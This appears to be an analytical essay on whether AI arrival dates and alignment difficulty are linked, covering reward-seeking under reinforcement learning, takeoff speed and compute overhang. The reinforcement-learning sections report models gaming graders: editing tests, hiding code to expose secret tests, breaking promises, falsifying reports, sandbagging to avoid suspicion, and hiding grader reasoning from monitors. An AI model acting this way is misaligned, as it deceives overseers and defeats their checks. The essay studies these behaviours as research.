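The middle row is the average of the positive and negative rows. A forecaster who considers a positive and a negative link equally likely should therefore use the same probabilities as someone who believes there is no link. This holds only if the two links are equally strong and equally likely. A forecaster who is 70% confident in the positive link should raise the chance of easy alignment from 40% to 45% after learning that AI will arrive early.

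Writers on AI governance often treat difficulty and timing as independent, so that a position on one implies nothing about the other. Some lay the two out as a grid and recommend a strategy for each combination. For example, they may recommend regulated, cooperative development if alignment is easy and AI is decades away, a race by the United States and its allies if alignment is easy but AI is under five years away, and a global moratorium if alignment is very hard and time is short.

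The grid is useful for looking up what to do in a known situation, because the best strategy for a cell doesn't depend on how likely that cell is. But governments have to prepare before they know which cell they are in, and the grid's equal squares don't show the odds. In the table, the case for a moratorium is strongest if AI is early and alignment is hard, which has a 24% chance with the positive link and 36% with the negative one. How much effort to put into preparing for a moratorium could therefore depend on the sign of the link. A moratorium would also move the world to a different cell, and the difficulty could change along with the date if a new paradigm took over in the meantime.

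Two opposing links between arrival date and alignment difficulty may cancel overall without cancelling at each date. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in the late 2020s, the mid-2030s or the early 2040s. In the first period, haste leads developers to build opaque systems, and alignment has a 30% chance of being easy. By the second, they have had time to make language models more transparent, and the chance is 60%. By the third, an unfamiliar paradigm has probably taken over, and the chance is 30% again. The correlation between date and difficulty is zero, and the overall chance of easy alignment is 40%, but that figure is 10 points too high for the first and last periods and 20 points too low for the middle one. A forecaster can avoid these errors by estimating difficulty separately for each period.

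Changing the arrival date may change how hard alignment is, even if a forecast shows no correlation between the two. Suppose early arrival is a good sign because it suggests that language models were enough to reach transformative AI, and an equally bad sign because it suggests haste. The two effects cancel, so a forecaster would correctly put the correlation at zero. But a government that sped up AI would add to the haste without making language models any more likely to be enough, so alignment would get harder.

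## Whether language models stay easy to align as they grow more capable

Early arrival is a good sign only if language models are still easy to align when they become transformative. Today's models learned human concepts and mostly decent habits from human text. If those habits weaken as the models improve, a forecaster who learns that transformative AI is coming soon can still infer that it will probably be a language model, but this will no longer be reassuring.

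If language models become harder to align as they grow more capable, the most likely cause is reinforcement learning. After pretraining, developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and an automatic grader scores the result. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its human author did, but the grader checks only whether the program works.

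Optimists think RLVR mostly sharpens skills that a model already has from text and leaves its character unchanged. Pessimists think enough RLVR teaches a model to do whatever scores well, at first alongside its human-like habits and later in place of them.

### What reinforcement learning did to o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The paper gives the example of a late version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but stray data next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

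Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model in the prompt that the grader rewards something else doesn't reliably distinguish them, since a capable model may suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote its code the way users supposedly liked it.

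The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained the models to change their beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and somebody else wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does what the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader. Earlier trial runs used documents that described only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that everyone else shared it, so the results didn't show whose preference a model was following.

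They applied this method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at successive stages of one long training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The first tests were about coding style, where neither choice is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described a conflict over style between the grader and either users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did, against all three parties. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the results changed much less during training. A general improvement in absorbing documents would have affected both kinds of conflict.

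The researchers then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its coding task. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
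|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They could make it honest, but only by convincing it that the grader wanted honesty. It then kept its word even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, had similar results.

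To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also used two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to edit the tests meant to check their work. In the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had taken up cheating less thoroughly, which is some reason to trust the measure.

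This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can change what a language model's good behaviour depends on. All four checkpoints had the same pretraining, so whatever o3 learned from human text did not prevent the change. But the evidence comes from one training run of an older model, on short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that companies give a model before release. The experiment therefore does not show how much reward-seeking remains in released models.

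In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light, or its graders too hard to fool, for reward-seeking to earn more reward. Alternatively, the fake documents may not have worked properly. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times, and they warn that when the method finds nothing in a new model, the set-up may be the cause. Too few models have been tested to assume that every kind of RLVR has the effect seen in o3.

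### Which traits spread in training

Several groups are trying to work out in advance which traits reinforcement learning will favour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let z measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let w be the factor by which a round of training makes that answer more or less common. The change in the average of z is then

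Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term, selection, is positive if answers that show the trait tend to get more reward, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. The second term covers changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait.

Small advantages compound quickly in training. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve guessing what the grader checks, and each round of training makes those attempts 1.2 times as common relative to the rest. Their share rises to just under 12% after one round and to 81% after twenty.

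The paper tested the equation by training a model on school mathematics problems and tracking features of its internal activity. Whether a feature initially correlated with correct answers helped predict the direction in which it later changed, but not the size of the change. These were ordinary features of a model solving mathematics problems, so the result supports the accounting method but doesn't show that harmful features spread.

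*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training on varied tasks favors reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader wants, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a company trains a model for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick specific to that task can be reinforced 1,000 times, as often as reward-seeking. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be reinforced only 10 times, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches the same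 conclusion with a toy model. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety makes it the dominant strategy, and the variety required follows roughly a power law in that starting probability. Companies that want AI to do every kind of work have good reason to train it on every kind of task, so this pressure would be strongest on the way to transformative AI.

However, trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy. When graders reward exactly that, it scores as well as reward-seeking, so training favors neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when a grader makes mistakes. Suppose that 5% of training tasks have a flawed grader, that serving the user earns nothing on those tasks, and that each strategy becomes more common in proportion to its score. Reward-seeking then grows about 5% per round relative to serving the user. If pretraining made serving the user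 100 times as common at the start, reward-seeking would take about 90 rounds to catch up, or about 460 if only 1% of tasks had a flawed grader.

These invented numbers describe the hopeful case fairly well. Pretraining gives good habits a head start, and careful developers can make it last. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* supports the first claim, since in its simulations the strategies a model tries at the start can determine which solution it ends up with. But if graders stay imperfect and training keeps growing, reward-seeking eventually catches up. Tasks also become harder to grade as models get better than the people checking them, so the share of flawed graders could rise just when developers need it to fall.

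Reinforcement learning can also encourage good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health and education, rewarding traits including truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on more than 80% of over 50 alignment benchmarks, many of which were unlike the training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got the same broad improvement on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

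So reinforcement learning does not have to damage alignment, but it is hard to tell what a model learned from it. A model that already seeks reward could learn from honesty training only that graders now check for honesty. It would then do well on benchmarks, where it expects to be graded. The OpenAI result would be much more reassuring if the trained models also passed the test with the fake documents and stayed honest after learning that graders no longer cared about honesty. Even that test might miss some cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks, although it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

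### Misbehaviour in the models of 2026

Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and any bad behaviour found in testing. Højmark and colleagues collected several findings from 2026 that resemble what they saw in o3. According to Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model once obtained an answer key without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In May, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that early versions guessed in their reasoning at what a grader would check. Monitoring of the model's internal activity also found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

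The card for Claude Fable 5, published in June, is the most informative of these because it follows one model through training. The model represented easy-to-exploit and hard-to-exploit environments differently, and the difference grew during training. The model also increasingly reasoned about graders without showing this in its written thoughts. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behavior, at least during training.

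Also in June, the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

METR's comparison comes closest to showing a trend across generations, because it used the same set-up for different models. But it doesn't quite isolate a change in motives, since a more capable model finds more ways to cheat and so can cheat more often even if it is no more willing to. Better detection would also raise the figure. The findings in Anthropic's cards each measure something different, so a forecaster can't use them to tell whether misbehaviour grew from one model to the next. They do show that awareness of graders continued after o3 and is not confined to one company.

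*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with some of their usual restrictions lifted.

Developers can also correct many faults once they know about them, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found that AI agents can now do some of that work. Such corrections would keep released models well behaved even if training kept producing new faults, as long as tests revealed them. Apollo Research has come to doubt that testing existing models is enough. It made evaluations its second priority in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now puts more effort into studying how behaviour changes as training grows,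 and the argument for a positive link depends on the same question.

### What friendly coding agents are evidence of

Many people are optimistic because of their everyday experience with coding agents. In February 2026 Liron, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and expects AI to end badly, told Steven Byrnes that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had slightly changed his mind. He used to think it would be hard even to have an AI make a cup of coffee, because any capable agent would pursue the task without limit. But Claude Code did a weekend's worth of programming in half an hour, then stopped and waited for instructions. An optimist would expect agents to keep following instructions as they grow more capable, because this one still did after its abilities had grown enormously.

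Byrnes replied that Claude's niceness is not evidence either way about more powerful future AI. He said that if he had to pick a number, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 90%.

A good record is stronger evidence that an agent tries to serve its users when an agent with other motives would be less likely to produce one. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a coding agent really tries to serve its users, and that such an agent has a 95% chance of a good record. If the alternative is an agent that pursues every task without limit, that agent might have only a 5% chance of a good record, so seeing one should raise the 70% to 98%. If the alternative is a reward-seeker that expects graders to catch bad behavior, it might have a 90% chance of a good record, so seeing one should raise the 70% only to 71%. Liron was right to give up his old fear, but the agent's record is very weak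 evidence about whether it is a reward-seeker.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes an example of the second kind of agent. The model could pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code, but it reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it does the job properly. To its user, it looks like an honest, competent programmer. This resembles the problem that begins at about level 6 of Martin's scale of difficulty, where good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment.

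Byrnes discounted today's agents for a different reason. He mainly expects a new paradigm to replace them, but he also explained what he thinks would happen if language models did develop into transformative AI. At present, he said, developers add a little reinforcement learning to a system that is mostly imitation. Pretraining and reinforcement learning may use similar amounts of computing power, but a model learns something from every word of its pretraining text, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it may work through a long task and learn only whether it succeeded.

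He mentioned a paper which found that a model trained with RLVR seldom produces an answer that it wouldn't have reached in a thousand tries before that training. He was unsure how far to trust research from outside the leading companies, but the finding fits his view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

But even a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model's character. If one attempt in a thousand involved deceiving a supervisor and those attempts scored best, training could make deception routine without giving the model any new ability. The late o3 checkpoint suggests that something like this can happen. Byrnes himself cited o3 as an early case of RLVR introducing some ruthlessness, and said that companies have since learned to limit the damage.

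Byrnes worries more about what comes after the thin layer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted "a country of geniuses in a data center", which Byrnes takes to mean AI systems that could spend a hundred years inventing new sciences and building on them. For such systems, he said, "I think you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both." With no human text to imitate, they could only keep whichever changes to their knowledge led to good results, and each round would replace a little more of what they had absorbed from people. Without such a test, he thinks, they would drift into nonsense.

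Optimists answer that a friendly model could stay in charge of the process and reject any plan or lesson that would harm people, which would make kindness part of what counts as a good result. Liron objects that the friendly part would be like a driver who can't keep up with an ever more powerful engine. Still, Byrnes has not shown that kindness must lose. He pointed out that he was guessing how a method would work when he doubts it can work at all.

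That doubt is the weaker part of his case. He had not installed a coding agent when he gave the interview, and he conceded that language models had got further than he would probably have guessed. They have advanced a lot since. But if they do learn to build up new knowledge without limit, his argument about ruthlessness applies to them directly. The argument could also hold for superintelligence but not for the first transformative AI, which might need only a modest amount of such learning. The link between date and difficulty depends on how much of this learning happens before transformative AI arrives.

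### How the evidence could change the link

In the earlier example with two routes to transformative AI, alignment had a 60% chance of being easy if scaling language models was enough and a 20% chance if a new paradigm was needed. New evidence about reinforcement learning mainly affects the 60% figure. The table varies that figure and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Chance that alignment is easy if scaling is enough | Easy, given early arrival | Easy, given late arrival | Difference |
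|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 60% | 52% | 28% | 24 points |
| 40% | 36% | 24% | 12 points |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The experiment on o3 and the system cards are reasons to move down the table. How far to move depends mostly on whether safety training removes reward-seeking or only hides it. A company could find out by running the test with fake documents on each new model just before release. If models' beliefs about the grader affected their behavior less with each generation while their abilities grew, a forecaster should move up the table. If those beliefs mattered more each time and safety training made no difference, the positive link would nearly disappear.

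The table assumes that language models are equally easy to align whether they become transformative early or late, which may be wrong. AI might arrive early because companies put enormous effort into reinforcement learning, in which case the earliest transformative models would be the ones furthest from the human text they were trained on. If alignment had only a 30% chance of being easy for those models, but still a 60% chance for language models that became transformative late, the overall chance would be 28% for both early and late arrival. The link between arrival date and alignment difficulty would disappear, even though language models would still be easier to align than their successors on either date.

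Early arrival could instead come from better pretraining, with little extra reinforcement learning. In that case, the language models that arrive later might be the ones with more reinforcement learning. If alignment had a 60% chance of being easy for early language models and a 40% chance for late ones, the overall chance of easy alignment would be 52% if AI arrives early and 24% if it arrives late, a slightly stronger link than in the original example. A forecaster who learns that AI is near should therefore ask which kind of training is producing the gains.

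## Whether early arrival means a faster or slower takeoff

Takeoff speed is another possible link between arrival date and alignment difficulty. In a slow takeoff, researchers have time to study strong systems and use each generation to help align the next, which makes their work more productive and reduces the time needed, D. The dependence is therefore positive if early arrival tends to bring a slow takeoff, since an early date is then a sign of easier alignment, and negative if early arrival tends to bring a fast one.

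### Why early arrival might mean a slow takeoff

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the best-known case that early arrival means a slower takeoff in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He expected the two to go together because AI labs could coordinate more easily in the near future and because the compute overhang would be smaller.

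A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI. Chips improve every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years and researchers find the missing algorithm ten years later than they might have. For the same money, developers could then run 32 times as many copies of the first AGI, on machines already in place. Had researchers found the algorithm ten years earlier, developers would have had to wait for better chips to run that many copies.

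Altman gave the argument only a few lines. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) lays it out step by step, though its two authors don't work at OpenAI and don't fully accept it. They concede at the start that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer, because it would give people just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument therefore depends on slow takeoff being more likely if AI comes soon than if it comes later.

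According to the article, AI labs may have been easier to coordinate in 2023 than they would be later. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Frontier models also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was building them. Later, there might be more labs, some of them Chinese, and the newcomers might be less cautious. According to the article, the overhang would probably grow if chip technology or funding suddenly improved, or if governments banned large training runs while chip production continued.

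Leading labs have since taken a small step toward coordination. Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a way of measuring progress that labs could share, and published OpenAI's figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). As he describes the idea, each lab would commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But sharing measurements is much easier than slowing down, and neither article shows that the labs would stop at a limit.

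One reader of the 2023 article objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so no company can simply choose a slow one. Another replied with two equally likely hypothetical worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, and speeding up AI lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is then 25% with speeding up and 3% without it. But almost all of this benefit comes from assuming that speeding up would help so much in the second world, which is what needs to be proved.

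### Idle chips and unspent money

Very early arrival could leave the largest overhang. If AI had become transformative in 2023, developers would have been using only a small part of the money that governments and investors could have raised, and would still have had years of rapid growth in computing power ahead of them. If AGI arrived after companies had already spent all they could, it would have much less room to grow.

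This objection is about unspent money, whereas Altman's argument is about idle chips. Developers can put idle chips to work within days, but they need years to turn money into new data centres. In the short run, they can only move computing power from one use to another. If a lab already uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes, switching the other half to that work would only double the amount. Unspent money could therefore speed up a takeoff that lasts several years but would do little to speed up one that lasts a few weeks.

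Trends in computing power suggest that early arrival would mean a faster takeoff. By one informal estimate, the models of 2028–2030 might use 900 times as much computing power in pretraining as GPT-4 did, compared with 8 to 15 times for models pretrained with the computing power available in 2024. Growth would then slow unless an AI company earned something like a trillion dollars a year. If this is right, developers in a takeoff beginning in 2027 could combine better software with rapidly growing computing power, while those in a takeoff beginning in 2035 would have to rely more on software alone.

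Altman's argument applies best when AI is late because of a pause. If researchers stop for ten years and then resume, unused computing power builds up in the meantime (a compute overhang). This could also happen if AI is late because an algorithm is missing. But if researchers keep working and AI is late because it needs a lot of computing power, they use new chips as they become available and no overhang builds up. A forecaster who learns only that AI will be late doesn't know why, so the compute overhang is a stronger argument against some ways of delaying AI than for treating an early date as good news. Altman later tried to raise money for new chip factories, which would add to any overhang.

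### What a year of takeoff is worth

Even if early arrival brings a slower takeoff, the extra time during takeoff has to make up for the years lost before it. The 2023 article argues that it could. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, much as in Bostrom's idea of a safety windfall. Governments tend to regulate technologies they have already seen, and people learn to cope with AI partly by using it.

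A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose takeoff begins in *a* years and lasts *s* years, and one year of alignment work during takeoff is worth *v* ordinary years. By the end of takeoff, researchers have done the equivalent of

W = a + vs

ordinary years of work. Compare a takeoff that begins in 4 years and lasts 3 with one that begins in 8 years and lasts 1. If v is 2, researchers do 10 years' worth of work in both cases. If v is 5, they do 19 years' worth in the early case and 13 in the late one. If alignment needs 16 years of work, as in the median case of the earlier example, only the early takeoff then leaves enough time. If v is 1, the late takeoff is better, by 9 years to 7.

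One reader of the article guessed that a pause gives researchers six more months now but loses them three months later, because better chips let AI progress faster once the pause ends. The pause then helps if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months beforehand for alignment research, and harms if it is worth more. Another reader thought a month during takeoff was worth ten beforehand. Combined with the first reader's figures, that would mean losing the equivalent of 30 months of work to gain 6.

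But v is an average over the whole takeoff, and some of that time may be worth very little. Researchers can't learn much from a system that is too dangerous to test, and a company in a race may not give them time to try. The calculation also includes work done right up to the end of takeoff, when it may be too late to use the results.

### Why early arrival might mean a fast takeoff

Forethought gives two reasons to expect the opposite, that an earlier takeoff would be faster. The first is that AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or producing more chips, and Forethought expects people to automate the faster of these feedback loops first. Improving software is faster than expanding chip production because researchers can try a new training method without waiting for anyone to build a factory. A takeoff in 2027 would therefore probably come mostly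 from better software, while one in 2045 would be more likely to depend on expanding chip production.

The second reason is that arrival and takeoff speed share a cause. If each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow to make, both arrival and takeoff will take longer. Suppose AI needs 8 more improvements to become transformative and another 10 to become superintelligent, and that researchers work 10 times as fast during takeoff because AI helps them. If each improvement takes 6 months at today's pace, transformative AI arrives in 4 years and takeoff lasts 6 months. If each takes 2 years, it arrives in 16 years and takeoff lasts 2 years. A forecaster who learned that transformative AI was 4 years away could therefore infer that takeoff would be short.

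This simple example assumes that AI speeds up research by the same amount throughout takeoff. In reality, each improvement could make AI a better researcher, while the next improvement could be harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt to describe how research labour and computing power for experiments combine:

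software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Suppose each doubling of software ability also doubles the labour that AI supplies, while computing power stays fixed. Research then becomes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, it takes 18% less time and takeoff accelerates. If it needs 1.6 times as much, it takes 9% longer and takeoff slows. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take about 2.4 years in the first case and 7.7 years in the second.

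How quickly improvements become harder therefore strongly affects the length of takeoff. It probably also affects the arrival date, because researchers face the same difficulty before AI becomes transformative. Both of Forethought's arguments imply that alignment tends to be harder when transformative AI arrives earlier, because early arrival goes with less time to study strong systems. But a shared cause of early arrival and fast takeoff doesn't mean that a delay would slow takeoff. If AI is about to arrive early because improvements are easy to make, they will still be easy after a pause.

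### Why a late paradigm could bring the most sudden takeoff

Forethought's second argument assumes that progress before transformative AI is a good guide to progress afterwards. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a break between the two. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and that researchers will eventually find by working out how the human brain learns. His evidence that this core exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar repeating units yet lets people learn everything from farming to rocketry. He thought brain-like AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, which would be late compared with the shortest timelines.

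Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system to human level. If so, the chips built for language models would create an enormous overhang of computing power, which would be larger the later the algorithm was found. Tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to train a superintelligence, so limits on large data centres would do little to slow takeoff.

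Byrnes also expects that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for language models, assumes millions of person-years. He attributes the difference to how language models and brain-like AI learn. A language model becomes useful early by imitating human text but then struggles to go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work out almost everything for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, and most of the hard work would be done by the time it reached human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, which taught itself board games. Getting that kind of system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that takes little more.

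Takeoff would then last between zero and two years. A developer far ahead of its rivals might extend takeoff by some months if it kept the algorithm secret and used its lead for testing. Byrnes thinks the new AI couldn't help much with alignment, because by the time it could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that takeoff would be more gradual because developers would use AI's advantages, such as speed and copying, to make up for its weaknesses before it reached human level. AI would then improve steadily instead of getting all these advantages at once. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that allows impressive systems but holds back superintelligence for hundreds of person-years, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is weak evidence against a slow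 takeoff, because nobody has built the system and unexpected engineering problems are common. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, though he mentions wheels on suitcases as an idea that people could have had much earlier.

Another weakness is his assumption that language models will remain ordinary research tools. Claude Opus 5.5's results in choosing AI experiments make this less likely than when he wrote. If language models help find the new paradigm, it could arrive early, and people would have powerful AI to help them study it. That would weaken the link between late arrival and a sudden takeoff.

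If Byrnes is right, late AI is more likely to take off suddenly, which implies positive dependence. Forethought could also be right, because its arguments can hold for language models and Byrnes's for what might replace them. In the earlier two-route example, scaling language models was enough in 40 of the 50 early worlds, and 40 of the 50 late worlds needed a new paradigm. The table adds invented chances of a slow takeoff to that example.

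| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff if scaling is enough | 30% | 70% |
| Slow takeoff if it takes a new paradigm | 5% | 5% |
| Slow takeoff overall | 25% | 18% |

A slow takeoff is more likely overall if AI arrives early, even though early arrival doesn't make it more likely on either route. This is because early AI usually comes from language models, while late AI usually comes from the paradigm that takes off suddenly. The result assumes that both routes are equally likely. A forecaster who is 90% confident that scaling language models is enough would put the chance of a slow takeoff at 29% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. The two chances are equal when that confidence is about two-thirds.

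### The acceleration of 2026

Recent evidence mostly concerns the language-model route. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki published this loss for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity, a related measure of how uncertain the model is about each next piece of text, fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

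This apparent start of a feedback loop also has a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI then combined two years of research in a new model, known as Spud, at roughly the time the trend changed. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems and then quickly scaled up its models with computing power it already had.

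If so, the sevenfold figure overstates the change, because some of the progress in 2026 was a backlog from earlier years. The two rates average about 0.04 to 0.05 a year over the whole period since GPT-3.5, only twice the earlier pace. The episode would also be a small example of what Altman feared, that delay leaves computing power unused and progress then jumps. But it happened on what may be a path to early arrival, so such overhangs can occur with early AI too.

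Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports other concerns about the measurements, including that the test data was limited and that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement.

Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving again. This matters for alignment because models pick up habits from human text during pretraining. Lorica cites Anthropic's warning that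 a limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides more direct evidence of a feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that its findings should make people expect both earlier arrival and a faster takeoff. He says AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected, which brings full automation of that research closer and makes progress more likely to keep accelerating afterwards. A common cause would produce this pattern, so it supports Forethought's negative link.

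Davidson is much more confident about the earlier date than about the faster takeoff. As Davidson explains, AI's extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of computing power. This rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would prevent acceleration, but it could still hold research back later. Some new algorithms also work well only in large training runs, so researchers would miss out on some gains if computing power stopped growing. In a made-up example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks losing those gains would probably slow takeoff only a little.

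Tadepalli is more doubtful that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the company would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power. Counting that extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of research, but if computing power is fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If extra computing power explains much of the recent acceleration, takeoff will depend heavily on how quickly companies can keep adding it.

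The acceleration may also have been a one-off. In November 2026, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic's models sped up because the company adopted the same change in training later, the speedup doesn't show that AI was improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A one-off improvement could bring transformative AI closer without making takeoff much faster.

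A forecaster who gives the two routes an equal chance might still lower the 30% chance that early language models take off slowly, because some of the 2026 acceleration probably came from AI improving AI. If the other figures in the table stay the same, lowering it below about 21% reverses the overall link. At 15%, a slow takeoff would have a 13% chance if AI arrived early and an 18% chance if it arrived late. The direction of the link therefore depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI improving AI, as well as on whether language models are enough.

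## What forecasters say about risk for each arrival date

Nearly all forecasters who have estimated the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in a particular period give a lower risk for later dates. These estimates don't settle whether alignment difficulty and arrival date are linked, because a later date would lower the risk even without a link, by leaving more time to prepare.

### Risk curves from Lifland and Metaculus

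elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, published an early forecast of this kind. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and he knew of no earlier survey that had asked how risk varies with the arrival date. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 50%.

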